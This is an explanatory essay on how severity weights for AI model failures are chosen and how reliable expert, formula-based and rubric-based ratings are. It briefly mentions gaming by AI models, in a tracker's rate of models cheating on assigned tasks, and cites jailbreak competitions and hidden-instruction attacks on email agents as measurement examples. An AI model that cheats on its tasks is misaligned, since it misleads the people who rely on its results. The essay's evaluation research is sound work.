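# Who should assign severity weights to AI model failures, and how reliable the weights are

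## What a severity weight is and how it changes a safety score

Safety evaluations of AI models mostly count failures. A failure is an output or action that the evaluation treats as wrong or harmful. An evaluator runs a model many times on questions, harmful requests or tasks with tools, checks each run for a failure, and turns the count into a rate that buyers and regulators compare. A severity weight is a number that makes some failures count more than others in that comparison. Without weights, a chatbot's error about the date of a treaty counts as much as its recommendation of a lethal drug dose.

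### Scores that count every failure once

Several prominent scores at the end of 2026 use no severity weights. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public competitions where people try to get models past their safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per attempt. GPT-6.1 Terra was broken least often, in 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL most often, in 11.4%. Each break adds one to the count, whatever the participant got out of the model.

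The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on December 1, 2026. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest. The average gives more weight to refusals. This weight balances caution against usefulness, but it doesn't distinguish between failures by severity.

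There is a decent case for counting all failures equally. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or the abuse of children, and equal counting distorts a score less if everything in the test is grave. Raters also agree more easily on a yes-or-no question than on a grade, and a plain percentage has no multiplier for a vendor to dispute.

Counting all failures equally becomes a problem when they are very unlike each other. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, grades models from Poor to Excellent on the percentage of their responses that violate its standard, and *AILuminate* (2025) applies this method to all hazards together. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards. Raters grade each response from 0 to 2 on whether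 it treats the hazardous behavior as acceptable, and again on whether it gives practical help. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. Every violation then counts the same, regardless of its grades.

Maple and colleagues tested eight models under attack. The models gave unsafe responses to 17.85% of prompts about indiscriminate weapons and 22.66% of prompts about intellectual property. The overall figure, 18.65%, is the simple average across eleven such hazards, each with 24 starting prompts, so a usable weapons instruction and a page of infringing text change it by the same amount. An unweighted score is therefore a weighted score with every weight set to 1. The mix of test prompts also affects the weighting, since copyright would have counted double if it had twice as many prompts.

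An unweighted failure rate can fall while severe failures become more common. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) studied AI agents that handle email, calendars and files, and attacks that hide instructions in the material these agents read. The usual success rate counts an attack the same whether the agent saves an attacker's note in a file that only the agent can read or gives an outsider standing access to a sensitive document. In one comparison, a defense cut the success rate against GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, while the number of runs in the two worst categories rose from one to three. With about 50 runs on each side, that rise could easily be luck. The drop in the success rate was also small, about four runs, but most readers would have taken it as good news.

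### Severity, frequency and exposure

A severity level is the grade that a rater gives to a failure, for example mild, moderate or severe. It describes only how bad the failure was, given that it happened. Expected harm in the world is roughly the product of severity, how often the failure happens, and how many people use the model in situations where it could happen.

Mixing up severity and frequency causes double counting. If a rater marks an error as severe because it is common, the grade already includes the frequency, and the total then multiplies that grade by the count. The number of people affected does not always belong in the severity either. If one email from an agent leaks the records of 10,000 patients, the number of patients counts toward the severity of that one failure. If 10,000 customers each get the same wrong opening hours, that is one mild failure with a large exposure.

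A test also measures frequency only under its own conditions. The 2.8% rate in Gray Swan's competition comes from people who were trying hard to break the models. Severity weights change only how much each break counts, so they can't turn that figure into a rate for ordinary users.

### The weighted total

The severity weight is the number attached to a level. To get an aggregate safety score, meaning one number that sums up many graded failures, an evaluator multiplies the count at each level by its weight, adds the results, and divides by the number of runs:

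**weighted total per run = (w₁ × n₁ + w₂ × n₂ + w₃ × n₃) ÷ N**

Here n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of mild, moderate and severe failures, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights, and N is the number of runs. A lower score is safer. Multiplying every weight by ten does not change the models' ranking, so only the ratios between weights matter, and the mild weight can be fixed at 1 for convenience.

Two hypothetical models are each run 1,000 times. Model A has 60 mild failures, 10 moderate and none severe. Model B has 20 mild, 6 moderate and 4 severe. The table gives the sums before they are divided by the 1,000 runs.

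| Weights (mild : moderate : severe) | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 (unweighted) | 70 | 30 | B |
| 1 : 2 : 3 | 60 + 20 + 0 = 80 | 20 + 12 + 12 = 44 | B |
| 1 : 8 : 24 | 60 + 80 + 0 = 140 | 20 + 48 + 96 = 164 | A |

The models are the same in every row of the table. With the mild weight set at 1, B scores worse than A exactly when the severe weight exceeds the moderate weight by more than 10. A buyer who thinks a severe failure is as bad as two or three mild ones will choose B, but one who thinks of severe failures as deaths will probably choose A.

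Gentle weights of this kind are in use. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) object that yes-or-no success rates obscure differences in how serious a model's failures are. Their own score gives harmful disclosures a weight of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for low, medium and high severity, a ratio of 1:2:3. Three low-severity disclosures therefore count as much as one high-severity disclosure, all else being equal. Other terms in the score reduce the penalty when the model adds a legal or ethical disclaimer, and reward safe alternatives.

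Weights can also have almost no effect on a score. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about building rules, with a weight of 3 for life-safety questions, 2 for compliance and 1 for general ones. The weights apply to questions rather than errors, so a trivial error and a dangerous one on the same question count equally. Most of the 150 questions carry the top weight, so weighting changes the error rate little. The total weight is 386, or about 2.57 per question, so even if every error fell on a life-safety question, the weighted error rate could be at most 3 ÷ 2.57, or about 1.17, times the plain one. In practice the weights raised the error rate by about 4%, and in 87 of the 95 runs with full records the difference between the two rates was within the margin of error.

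Weights also don't affect which model ranks as safer when one model is better on every measure. Gray Swan's tracker reports separate rates for help with chemical weapons, help with biological weapons, and cheating on assigned tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates were 1.4%, 2.9% and 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon's were 5.7%, 6.2% and 8.0%, so Astra ranks as safer under any positive weights. The ranking of Models A and B does depend on the weights, because each model is worse than the other on at least one type of failure.

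### Why a grade does not supply a weight

Mild, moderate and severe form an ordinal scale, which means the levels have an order but the steps between them have no known size. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, because you can't tell from them whether second place was a second or an hour behind first. A ratio scale, such as length or money, has equal units and a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one amount is ten times another.

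The weighted total needs a ratio scale, because weights of 24 for severe and 1 for mild treat one severe failure as exactly as bad as 24 mild ones. A rater who grades a failure "severe" hasn't said how many mild failures it equals. The weights 1, 2, 3 and the weights 1, 8, 24 both match the order of the rater's grades, but they lead to different conclusions about which model is safer.

When severity levels are numbered, it is easy to miss that the numbers only rank the failures and don't measure how much worse one is than another. On Owiredu-Ashley's scale, which runs from 0 to 6, level 2 is a reversible action that affects only the user, and level 4 is an effect that reaches another person or a shared system. The numbering is no reason to count level 4 as twice as bad as level 2. Owiredu-Ashley mostly avoids the problem by reporting the share of runs at each level. This is an honest way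 to present ordinal grades because it doesn't assume how far apart they are, but readers choosing a model still have to decide how much each level should count.

So the weights need some support from outside the grades. Any faults in the grades also carry over to the weights, including the distortion caused by putting failures of very different severity into one level.

### Reliability and validity

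Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same failure agree, while validity is how well a rating tracks the harm it is meant to measure. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford's AIMS Lab, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but always wrong. Raters can likewise agree closely on a severity grade because they share a mistake. Adding more raters averages out random disagreement but does not correct the shared mistake.

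Simple agreement is a poor measure of reliability when one answer is much more common than the others, and severe failures are usually rare. Suppose two raters sort 100 failures into "severe" and "not severe", and each calls 10 of them severe. They agree on 84 of the 100, but if both had assigned their ten "severe" labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible: (84 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.11, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 18 failures that at least one rater called severe, both raters called only 2 severe.

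Weighted kappa extends the idea to ordered levels by penalising larger gaps more. In the common quadratic version, a two-level disagreement, such as mild against severe, counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. A related measure, the intraclass correlation (ICC), is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the failures rather than from the raters. An ICC near 1 means that the failures differ and the raters see the same differences, while a low ICC means that a grade depends heavily on who gave it. Quadratic-weighted kappa is an estimate of the ICC.

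Neither figure depends on the severity weights. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalizes a mild–moderate disagreement as much as a moderate–severe one, but under weights of 1:8:24, the first changes the total by 7 points and the second by 16. If a second rater called two of Model B's four severe failures moderate, B's total would fall from 164 to 132, below A's 140, and B would look safer again. Those two changed grades in 1,000 runs would hardly affect kappa.

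Grades preserve detail that a yes-or-no verdict discards, but they also tend to be less reliable. When nine reviewers independently judged the same 40 responses for Maple and colleagues, reliability was 0.88 for the final safe-or-unsafe judgment, but 0.54 and 0.63 for the grades underlying it. Part of the gap arises because only a grade of 2 counts as a violation, so reviewers who split between 0 and 1 still reach the same verdict. Forty responses is a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect.

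### Five candidates for setting the weights

Experts can grade failures against a rubric, a set of written criteria, often with anchors, which are worked examples that define each level. Where a right answer exists, a formula can compute severity from how far the model's answer is from it. A model judge, a language model that grades model outputs, can rate far more failures than any panel of people could read. Records of real incidents can supply weights in money, injuries or lost time, which are already ratio scales. People exposed to the harm, such as patients who would take the wrong dose, can say how many small failures they would accept to avoid one large one.

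## Experts rating failures against a written rubric

How bad a failure is depends on its consequences, which often aren't clear from the text. A reader without medical training can't tell whether advice to swap one heart drug for another is harmless or deadly, but a cardiologist usually can. Experts can also explain their grades, so a vendor can dispute a particular grade rather than the whole score. A written rubric gives raters a shared definition of each severity level, and if the levels have anchors, such as example failures, an outsider can check whether a rater followed the definition.

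Research on machine translation offers some evidence that expertise matters. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of rating the same translations. In a 2020 Chinese–English contest, crowd workers ranked one human translation last of nine entries, while professional translators who marked every error and its severity ranked it second of ten. The marking scheme probably doesn't explain the difference, because a separate group of professionals who only scored each passage from 0 to 6 also ranked both human translations highest.

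These experts supply only grades. In the two schemes described next, researchers chose the weights by watching how the ranking of systems behaved.

### Translation errors: MQM

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework for rating translations that came out of European research projects in the 2010s. A professional translator reads a translation beside its source, highlights each error, and gives it a category, such as grammar or mistranslation, and a severity level. Each level has a weight, and the penalty for a segment, usually a sentence or so, is the sum of the weights of its errors. *RUBRIC-MQM* (Kim, 2025) gives the default weights as 0 for neutral (a matter of taste), 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for critical.

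Freitag and colleagues adapted the scheme for research and dropped the critical level because they expected raters to disagree about the boundary between major and critical errors. They give the weight of 25 to "non-translation", a segment so garbled that nobody can pick out individual errors. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so a segment with five major errors also scores 25.

The researchers chose the weight of 5 by fixing minor errors at 1 and trying every weight for major errors from 1 up to 10, which they describe as the MQM standard's recommendation. For each weight, they resampled the test data to see how much the ranking of systems changed. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart. This is a sensible way to set weights for a contest, but nobody asked readers whether a major error is five times as bad for them as a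 minor one.

The exact weight also seems to have mattered little. For the eight machine systems in the Chinese–English test, minor errors added between 0.75 and 0.81 points per segment, while major errors added between 4.26 and 5.08. The ranking therefore depended almost entirely on major errors, and a wide range of weights would have produced nearly the same order.

Agreement between annotators is moderate. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English from the 2021 study, and reports lower agreement for ratings without error marking. So the rubric seems to improve reliability, even if professionals reach similar conclusions about the best translations without it.

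These figures mix two tasks, finding an error and grading it. Later work suggests that finding errors is a large part of the difficulty. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) measured how often two translators highlighted the same characters, giving half credit where they marked the same text but disagreed about its severity. Two raters who highlighted identical text but disagreed about every severity would score 0.5. Actual pairs scored 0.31 on Chinese–English and 0.32 on English–German, so they were often marking different text.

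In the same study, translators reviewed finished annotations. When the annotations were their own, they changed the category, extent or severity of only 6–8% of the errors they had marked. But they also marked new errors equal to 30% of the original number in Chinese–English and 41% in English–German.

Raters agree more on serious errors. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the overlap between rounds of human annotation was 0.33 for minor errors and higher for major ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Overall it was at most 0.51. This is mildly encouraging for severity weighting, since raters are more consistent about the errors that count most. Because the overlap is imperfect, a safety evaluation should account for missed failures as well as wrong severity grades. Under MQM's weights, a rater who calls a major error minor lowers the penalty by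 4 points, and one who misses it lowers the penalty by 5.

### Medical advice: NOHARM

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of the search problem by grading possible failures in advance. Its cases are based on written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed to protect the patients. The 2026 version has 100 cases in ten specialties, and each case has ten variants that alter the presentation but not the right advice.

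For each case, eight language models proposed good and bad actions that a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. The researchers merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings. When a model answers a case, another language model checks which of the listed actions its answer contains, and the physicians' existing ratings give the severity of each mistake.

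The physicians rate each action on a scale from 1 to 9. A 9 means that the doctor should take the action and that omitting it could cause severe harm. A 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm. The rating's distance from the midpoint, 5, determines the severity level.

| Rating | Severity level | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | Severe | 24 |
| 2 or 8 | Moderate | 8 |
| 3 or 7 | Mild | 1 |
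| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | 1/3 |

These weights, under which Model A looked safer than Model B, came from a comparison of rankings, not from the physicians. Wu and colleagues ranked all the models under many combinations of weights and compared each ranking with those produced by slightly different weights. They then took the lowest weights at which neighboring rankings reached a Kendall's tau of 0.95. Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair, and 0.95 means that only about one pair of models in forty changes order.

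This stability is useful because arguing over whether a severe failure should count 23 or 25 won't change the ranking much, but it doesn't show that the weights are right. Weights of 1:2:3 and 1:8:24 rank Models A and B in opposite orders, yet changing any weight by one unit reverses neither ranking, because both sets of weights are well away from the point at which the models change places.

The search also tends to select steep weights. If the severe weight is high enough, severe failures determine nearly the whole ranking, and small changes to any weight no longer matter. Choosing the lowest weights that pass the test reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

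The benchmark's most striking result doesn't use the weights. Depending on the model, advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while recommending nothing could have done so in 37%. Recommending nothing can cause harm only by omission, so 37% is the share of cases with at least one action that the physicians thought severely harmful to leave out. Omissions made up more than 80% of the models' severe errors.

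The baseline helps avoid the common mistake of treating a cautious or silent model as safe. It is also a low standard for something meant to stand in for a specialist. The rates do not predict how many patients would be injured. Wu and colleagues found that their automatic grader was very strict about omissions. It often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, though a doctor might well have inferred the action.

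### What 95.5% concordance means

Wu and colleagues report that their physicians were concordant on 95.5% of the actions rated appropriate or inappropriate. Three ratings of an action count as concordant if they lie within two points of each other. The rule comes from the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, an established procedure in which expert panels judge whether the benefits of a treatment outweigh its harms. The rule works well for that purpose because ratings of 7, 8 and 9 all mean that the treatment should be given.

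The concordance criterion is far too loose to test agreement about severity, because ratings of 7, 8 and 9 also mean mild, moderate and severe, with weights of 1, 8 and 24. Three physicians who agree that an action is appropriate would always be concordant, even if they chose among 7, 8 and 9 at random.

A stricter measure of agreement is more informative. In 84% of cases, all three ratings were identical, or two were identical and the third was one point away. Ratings picked at random from 7, 8 and 9 would meet this standard 56% of the time (15 of the 27 possible combinations), so the physicians clearly agreed about severity to some extent. But ratings of 8, 8 and 9 also meet it, even though they split the panel between weights of 8 and 24.

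The benchmark combines the ratings in a way that makes the disagreement matter less than the concordance figure suggests. An action counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it drops one level, for instance to moderate. A 9 from only one physician therefore can't give an action the weight of 24, and the 24-fold difference in weight between a 7 and a 9 never carries over directly into a score.

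A threefold gap remains, and a single rater can cause it. The benchmark's main score includes the weighted share of appropriate actions that a model's answer covers. In a case with four such actions, one severe if omitted, one moderate and two mild, the weights add up to 34. A model that leaves out only the severe one covers 10 of the 34 points, or 29%. If one of the three physicians had chosen 8 instead of 9 for that action, the weights would add up to 18, and the same answer would cover 56%.

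Unanimity also has a cost of its own. It makes overcalls rare, meaning ratings higher than the failure deserves, but it misses many failures that really are severe. Imagine 1,000 actions, of which 100 are truly severe, and physicians who each recognize a severe action 80% of the time and overcall a lesser one 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the two rules give very different results:

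| Rule | Truly severe actions found (of 100) | Lesser actions wrongly called severe (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 51 | 7 |
| Two of three are enough | 90 | 94 |

With a majority vote, more than half of the "severe" labels would be wrong. Unanimity is better for a benchmark whose main finding concerns severe harm, provided readers understand that the severe-harm rate includes only harms that every rater called severe. Because of this restriction, the range of 2.9% to 24.6% is more likely too low than too high.

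Wu and colleagues concede that "severe harm attribution is inherently noisy", but they also cite kappas of about 0.8 in support of their severe ratings. Those kappas measure whether two graders agree that a model's answer contains a listed action. Physicians reached 0.78 with each other on that task, and the automatic grader reached 0.80 with the physicians. Graders who agree that an answer leaves out a blood test can still disagree about whether the omission is dangerous.

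### Points written by physicians: HealthBench

In HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, physicians set the points themselves. For 5,000 conversations about health, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 grading criteria. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. A model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of those points divided by the maximum possible.

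In a hypothetical rubric for replies to a message about chest pain, a physician might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining possible causes, 3 for plain language, and −9 for advice to wait until morning. The best possible total is 18. An answer that explains the causes plainly but doesn't mention an ambulance gets 8 of 18, or 44%. If it also tells the user to wait until morning, its score drops to −1, or about −6%.

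Unlike MQM and NOHARM, this method lets the expert who understands the case decide how heavily to penalize each mistake in it. But with whole-number points, the largest penalty can be at most ten times the smallest, so a physician can't record a judgment that one lethal error outweighs 24 trivial ones. Dividing by the best possible total also changes the weights. A 10-point penalty lowers the score by 50 percentage points in a conversation worth 20 points, but by only about 17 in one worth 60. Physicians may also use the numbers differently, so an 8 from one could mean the same as a 5 from another.

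*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study of other rubrics, lists nine ways a rubric can fail, called RIFT. Three make graders inconsistent: vague words such as "clear", facts the grader can't check, and single criteria that bundle several demands. The other six make the rubric measure the wrong thing. It may omit a requirement, require more than the task does, test the same thing twice, reward padding, serve the wrong goal, or assign points out of proportion to importance. Testing the same thing twice also adds hidden weight, since two 5-point criteria together deduct 10 points for one mistake.

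Their example of badly set points is a rubric for a memo on whether to hold a project back for outside review. It gives 5 points each for the right filename, a correct statistic and clear headings, but only 1 point for the right recommendation. A memo that makes the wrong recommendation can still score 15 out of 16.

Aich and colleagues examined how often rubrics give more points to less essential criteria. They used 60 rubrics that human experts had written for office work and command-line tasks, and had five simulated experts, personas generated by a language model, vote on which criteria were essential. Of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, 10 gave more points to the less essential criteria. On average, criteria with more votes were worth more points, but the rank correlation was weak, at about 0.2.

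The ten negative correlations do not establish that a fifth of experts get their weights backwards. The panel consisted of AI personas, and where it disagreed with the human author, the author may have been right. In a rubric with a dozen criteria, chance alone also moves a rank correlation by about 0.3 in either direction, so some of the negative results are probably noise.

The same study also found, more convincingly, that an answer that failed the essential criterion worth the fewest points and met all the others would still keep 95% of the score on average. This is largely because the rubrics were long and the panel called most criteria essential, so each one held a small share of the points. But any long rubric that adds up points has the same weakness, and a dangerous statement in an otherwise excellent answer may barely lower its score. Proofreading the rubric won't reveal the problem.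 When Aich and colleagues deliberately moved points away from essential criteria, 16 of their 17 other measures of rubric quality did not change, because those measures don't take the points into account.

### How far experts agree on severity elsewhere

The worst result comes from radiology. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), two board-certified radiologists and one senior resident each graded the wrong answers to 169 multiple-choice questions. They rated the harm that would probably follow if a clinician chose each answer as low, moderate or high. Pairs of raters agreed on 35% of the answers, and chance alone would have given 34%. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.02.

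Farajiamiri and colleagues still report that 72% of the errors were of moderate or high severity. Labels this unreliable can't support that figure. The study used the label that at least two raters chose, or the middle one if all three differed. Under that rule, three people labeling at random would put 74% of the answers in the top two levels.

The radiologists agreed much less than the physicians in NOHARM seem to have, and the difference in task probably explains a good deal of the gap. The physicians rated a specific action for a specific patient, while the radiologists had to imagine what a clinician would do after a wrong diagnosis and whether someone would notice in time. Farajiamiri and colleagues suggest that raters may have mixed the size of the harm with guesses about how easily others could detect or reverse it. Some of the questions were also technical and led to no obvious treatment.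 The comparison isn't exact, though, because NOHARM's concordance makes no correction for chance, and the radiologists might have scored reasonably well on a measure that counted ratings one level apart as agreement.

Security analysts rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a rubric that tries to avoid such guesswork. They record whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs a password, or needs the victim to click on something, and how far an attack would expose, alter or block data. A published formula then turns these answers into a score from 0 to 10, so analysts don't have to judge overall severity themselves. Reliability ought to be the system's strong point, though whether high scores go with real attacks is a separate question of validity.

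Expert ratings made against a written rubric aren't especially reliable. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS, a system for scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities, and found that they answered some of its questions inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings from before. Two experts may disagree because their experience or values differ, but these were changes in the same person's ratings. CVSS calculates scores with a fixed formula, but the answers that go into it still depend on judgment.

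Disagreement among raters affects results most at the top of the scale, where failures are few and weights are high. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, planted harmful suggestions in notes from a simulated doctor and counted how many various models repeated. Clinicians had graded each suggestion as mild, moderate, severe or potentially fatal on a World Health Organization scale. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal suggestions, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting repeated 25.9%. Those percentages match 21 and 7 out of 27. If the top level does contain only 27 suggestions, moving one in or out can change a model's rate by up to about 3 percentage points.

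### More raters, second looks and better anchors

The obvious remedy is to ask more people. If the raters' errors are independent and their grades go into an average, a standard result called the Spearman–Brown formula gives the gain:

**reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

Here r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. If r is 0.54, the lower of the two figures for grades in MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark, four raters bring the reliability to 0.82. If r is 0.02, as with the radiologists, it would take nearly 200 raters to reach 0.8. (Kappa and r are not quite the same quantity, but the order of magnitude holds.) Adding raters therefore works well when disagreement is moderate, but it is impractical when the raters don't understand the task in the same way.

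The formula applies to averages, not to rules that require unanimity. If each physician recognizes a severe action 80% of the time, three will all recognize it 51% of the time and five only 33%. A benchmark that requires unanimity will therefore find fewer severe failures as it adds raters, and the models it tests will seem to have become safer. Averaging the weights instead of voting on the level would avoid this. Ratings of 9, 9 and 8 would then give a weight of 18.7, where NOHARM's rule gives 8. But a single rater's overcall would count again, since ratings of 7, 7 and 9 would give a weight of 8.7.

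Wu and colleagues note that their specialists came mainly from academic medical centers and that the ratings cover only medical harm, not costs to the patient or the health system. Adding more specialists from the same hospitals would make the ratings more reliable, but it wouldn't bring in views from other settings or account for those costs.

In adjudication, someone reviews and corrects the first rater's work. The clearest measure of its benefit comes from a translation study by Riley and colleagues, which tested how often two separate groups of translators agreed on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal. After both groups' annotations were reviewed, agreement rose from 57% to 66% for English–German and from 53% to 57% for Chinese–English. The groups shared no members, so the increase isn't just due to reviewers copying the people they were then compared with. Most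 of the benefit came from catching missed errors, though, so it may be smaller where the failures are already known and only their severity is in doubt.

Reviewers also defer to existing annotations. Riley and colleagues marked false major errors at random places in some translations without telling the reviewers. On average, reviewers left 13% of these marks untouched in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, and one reviewer kept 79%. This suggests having the second rater write down a severity grade before seeing the first rater's, and discussing only the cases where the grades differ.

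Better anchors address the cause of the disagreement more directly. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels and describes each one mostly by what the doctor or model did. A major deviation, the worst level, is a contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed sign of a life-threatening condition. A minor one might be ordering a test too early. A rater can look up whether a dose is unsafe without having to predict what will happen to the patient, which removes much of the guesswork that troubled the radiologists.

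How much this improves reliability is less clear. A model judge using the rubric gave the same grade as physicians to 178 of 200 treatment plans, or 89%. But Bergamaschi and colleagues had tuned the judge on those same plans, and agreement between a model and physicians doesn't measure how often two physicians would agree. Major deviations, the worst level, also appeared in less than 1% of every model setup's answers on the study's main benchmark. At that rate, 200 plans would contain two at most, and the judge could misgrade both and still reach 89%. Anyone testing a severity rubric should collect enough severe failures to report agreement on them separately.

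Freitag and colleagues removed the critical level from MQM, so raters can't disagree about which errors are critical. But a translation that changes the dose on a medicine label then gets a 5-point penalty, the same as any other major error.

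## Severity computed from the distance to the right answer

When a question has a known right answer, a formula can compute severity as the distance between that answer and the model's. This avoids much of the disagreement among experts and the inconsistency in each expert's own ratings. Once someone has recorded the right answers, the calculation needs no raters and little computing power, even for a million outputs. Two laboratories that run the same code on the same outputs get the same number, and a vendor who disputes it can check the arithmetic.

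For a few failures, the distance to the right answer equals the harm. If an AI agent overpays an invoice by $500, the customer loses $500, and dollars form a ratio scale. For other failures, distance is useless. The right response to a request for a nerve agent recipe is a refusal, but no measure of how far a recipe is from a refusal will show whether the recipe works. Labels, transcripts and reports are harder cases, because a distance is easy to compute but may have little to do with harm.

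### Steps in a class hierarchy

Image classifiers choose a label for each picture from a fixed list, which researchers can arrange as a tree of categories. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) measures the severity of a wrong label by the height in the tree of the lowest common ancestor, the smallest category that contains both the right label and the model's label.

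Suppose the top category divides into animals and vehicles, animals divide into cats and dogs, and vehicles divide into cars and boats. The labels at the bottom, such as Siamese or ambulance, have height 0. Cats have height 1, animals 2, and the top category 3. For a picture of a Siamese cat, the formula gives these severities:

| Model's answer | Smallest category containing both | Severity |
|---|---|---|
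| Tabby | Cats | 1 |
| Beagle | Animals | 2 |
| Ambulance | Top category | 3 |

Each severity is a number of levels in the tree, so it depends on how finely someone divided the tree. If the tree had an extra level for felines between cats and animals, calling the Siamese a beagle would have a severity of 3 instead of 2.

Bertinetto and colleagues applied the measure to well-known classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Error rates had fallen sharply over the years, but the severity of the remaining mistakes, which accuracy doesn't measure, had hardly changed.

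However, averaging severity over mistakes alone can make a worse model look better. With weights of 1:2:3, Model A's 70 failures have an average severity of 1.14 and Model B's 30 have an average of 1.47. If Model B made another 100 mild mistakes, its average would drop to 1.11, below Model A's, even though it had become worse. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found a similar effect in two training methods. At some settings, they lowered average severity largely by adding mild mistakes, while severe ones stayed about as common.

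The remedy is to count right answers as zero and average over every picture, much as the weighted total divides by all runs. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) reports both averages for a classifier of food photographs. One set of prompts gave 90.81% accuracy and an average severity of 2.45 per mistake, and another gave 91.39% and 2.51. The first set has the lower severity per mistake, but the second has the lower severity per picture, at 0.22 compared with 0.23.

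Better averaging doesn't help if closeness in the tree has little to do with harm. The death cap, a mushroom that can destroy the liver, belongs to the same genus as the edible Caesar's mushroom. A biological hierarchy counts confusing the two as the smallest possible mistake, and mistaking a death cap for a bicycle, which would poison nobody, as about the largest. Related fungi also tend to look alike, as *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning* (2024) notes, so a classifier is especially likely to make the mistakes that the hierarchy treats as mild.

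The height is also the same whichever class is mistaken for the other, although the harm differs. *Danish Fungi 2020* (2021) points out that mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is worse than the opposite, which only makes someone miss a meal.

Bertinetto and colleagues' motivating example has the same problem. They argue that a self-driving car makes a less serious mistake if it takes a lamppost for a tree than if it takes a person for a tree. But ImageNet's labels come from WordNet, a database of word meanings that puts people and trees under organisms and lampposts under artifacts, so the mistake about the person counts as milder in that hierarchy.

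A different tree would give different severities. If its first split separated poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, the death cap and Caesar's mushroom would be as far apart as two mushrooms can be. The photographs don't determine which tree to use, so choosing one is a judgment about severity. *FungiTastic* (2024) makes that judgment explicit in one of its tests, which penalizes calling a poisonous species edible much more heavily than the reverse and doesn't derive the penalty from any distance.

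### What an expert panel made of ImageNet mistakes

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a strong classifier made on part of ImageNet. A panel of five found that 298 of them (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was right or debatable or ImageNet's label was faulty. A distance formula would still have given these answers a positive severity, because it treats the recorded label as correct.

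The panel called 40.7% of the remaining 378 mistakes major and the rest minor. Vasudevan and colleagues also checked WordNet distance against the type of mistake. When the two labels shared a parent category, 80.9% of mistakes were fine-grained, meaning the model had confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog. At a distance of three levels, 54.3% were still fine-grained. The panel even classified confusing "goblet" with "vase" as fine-grained, though the two are four levels apart.

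So distance roughly tracks similarity, with many exceptions. This is only indirect evidence about severity, because the comparison didn't use the panel's major and minor grades. Those grades don't measure harm either, since a mistake counted as major if a person who understood the labels would find it obviously wrong. Confusing a death cap with an edible lookalike would probably count as minor, yet people die from it because the mistake isn't obvious.

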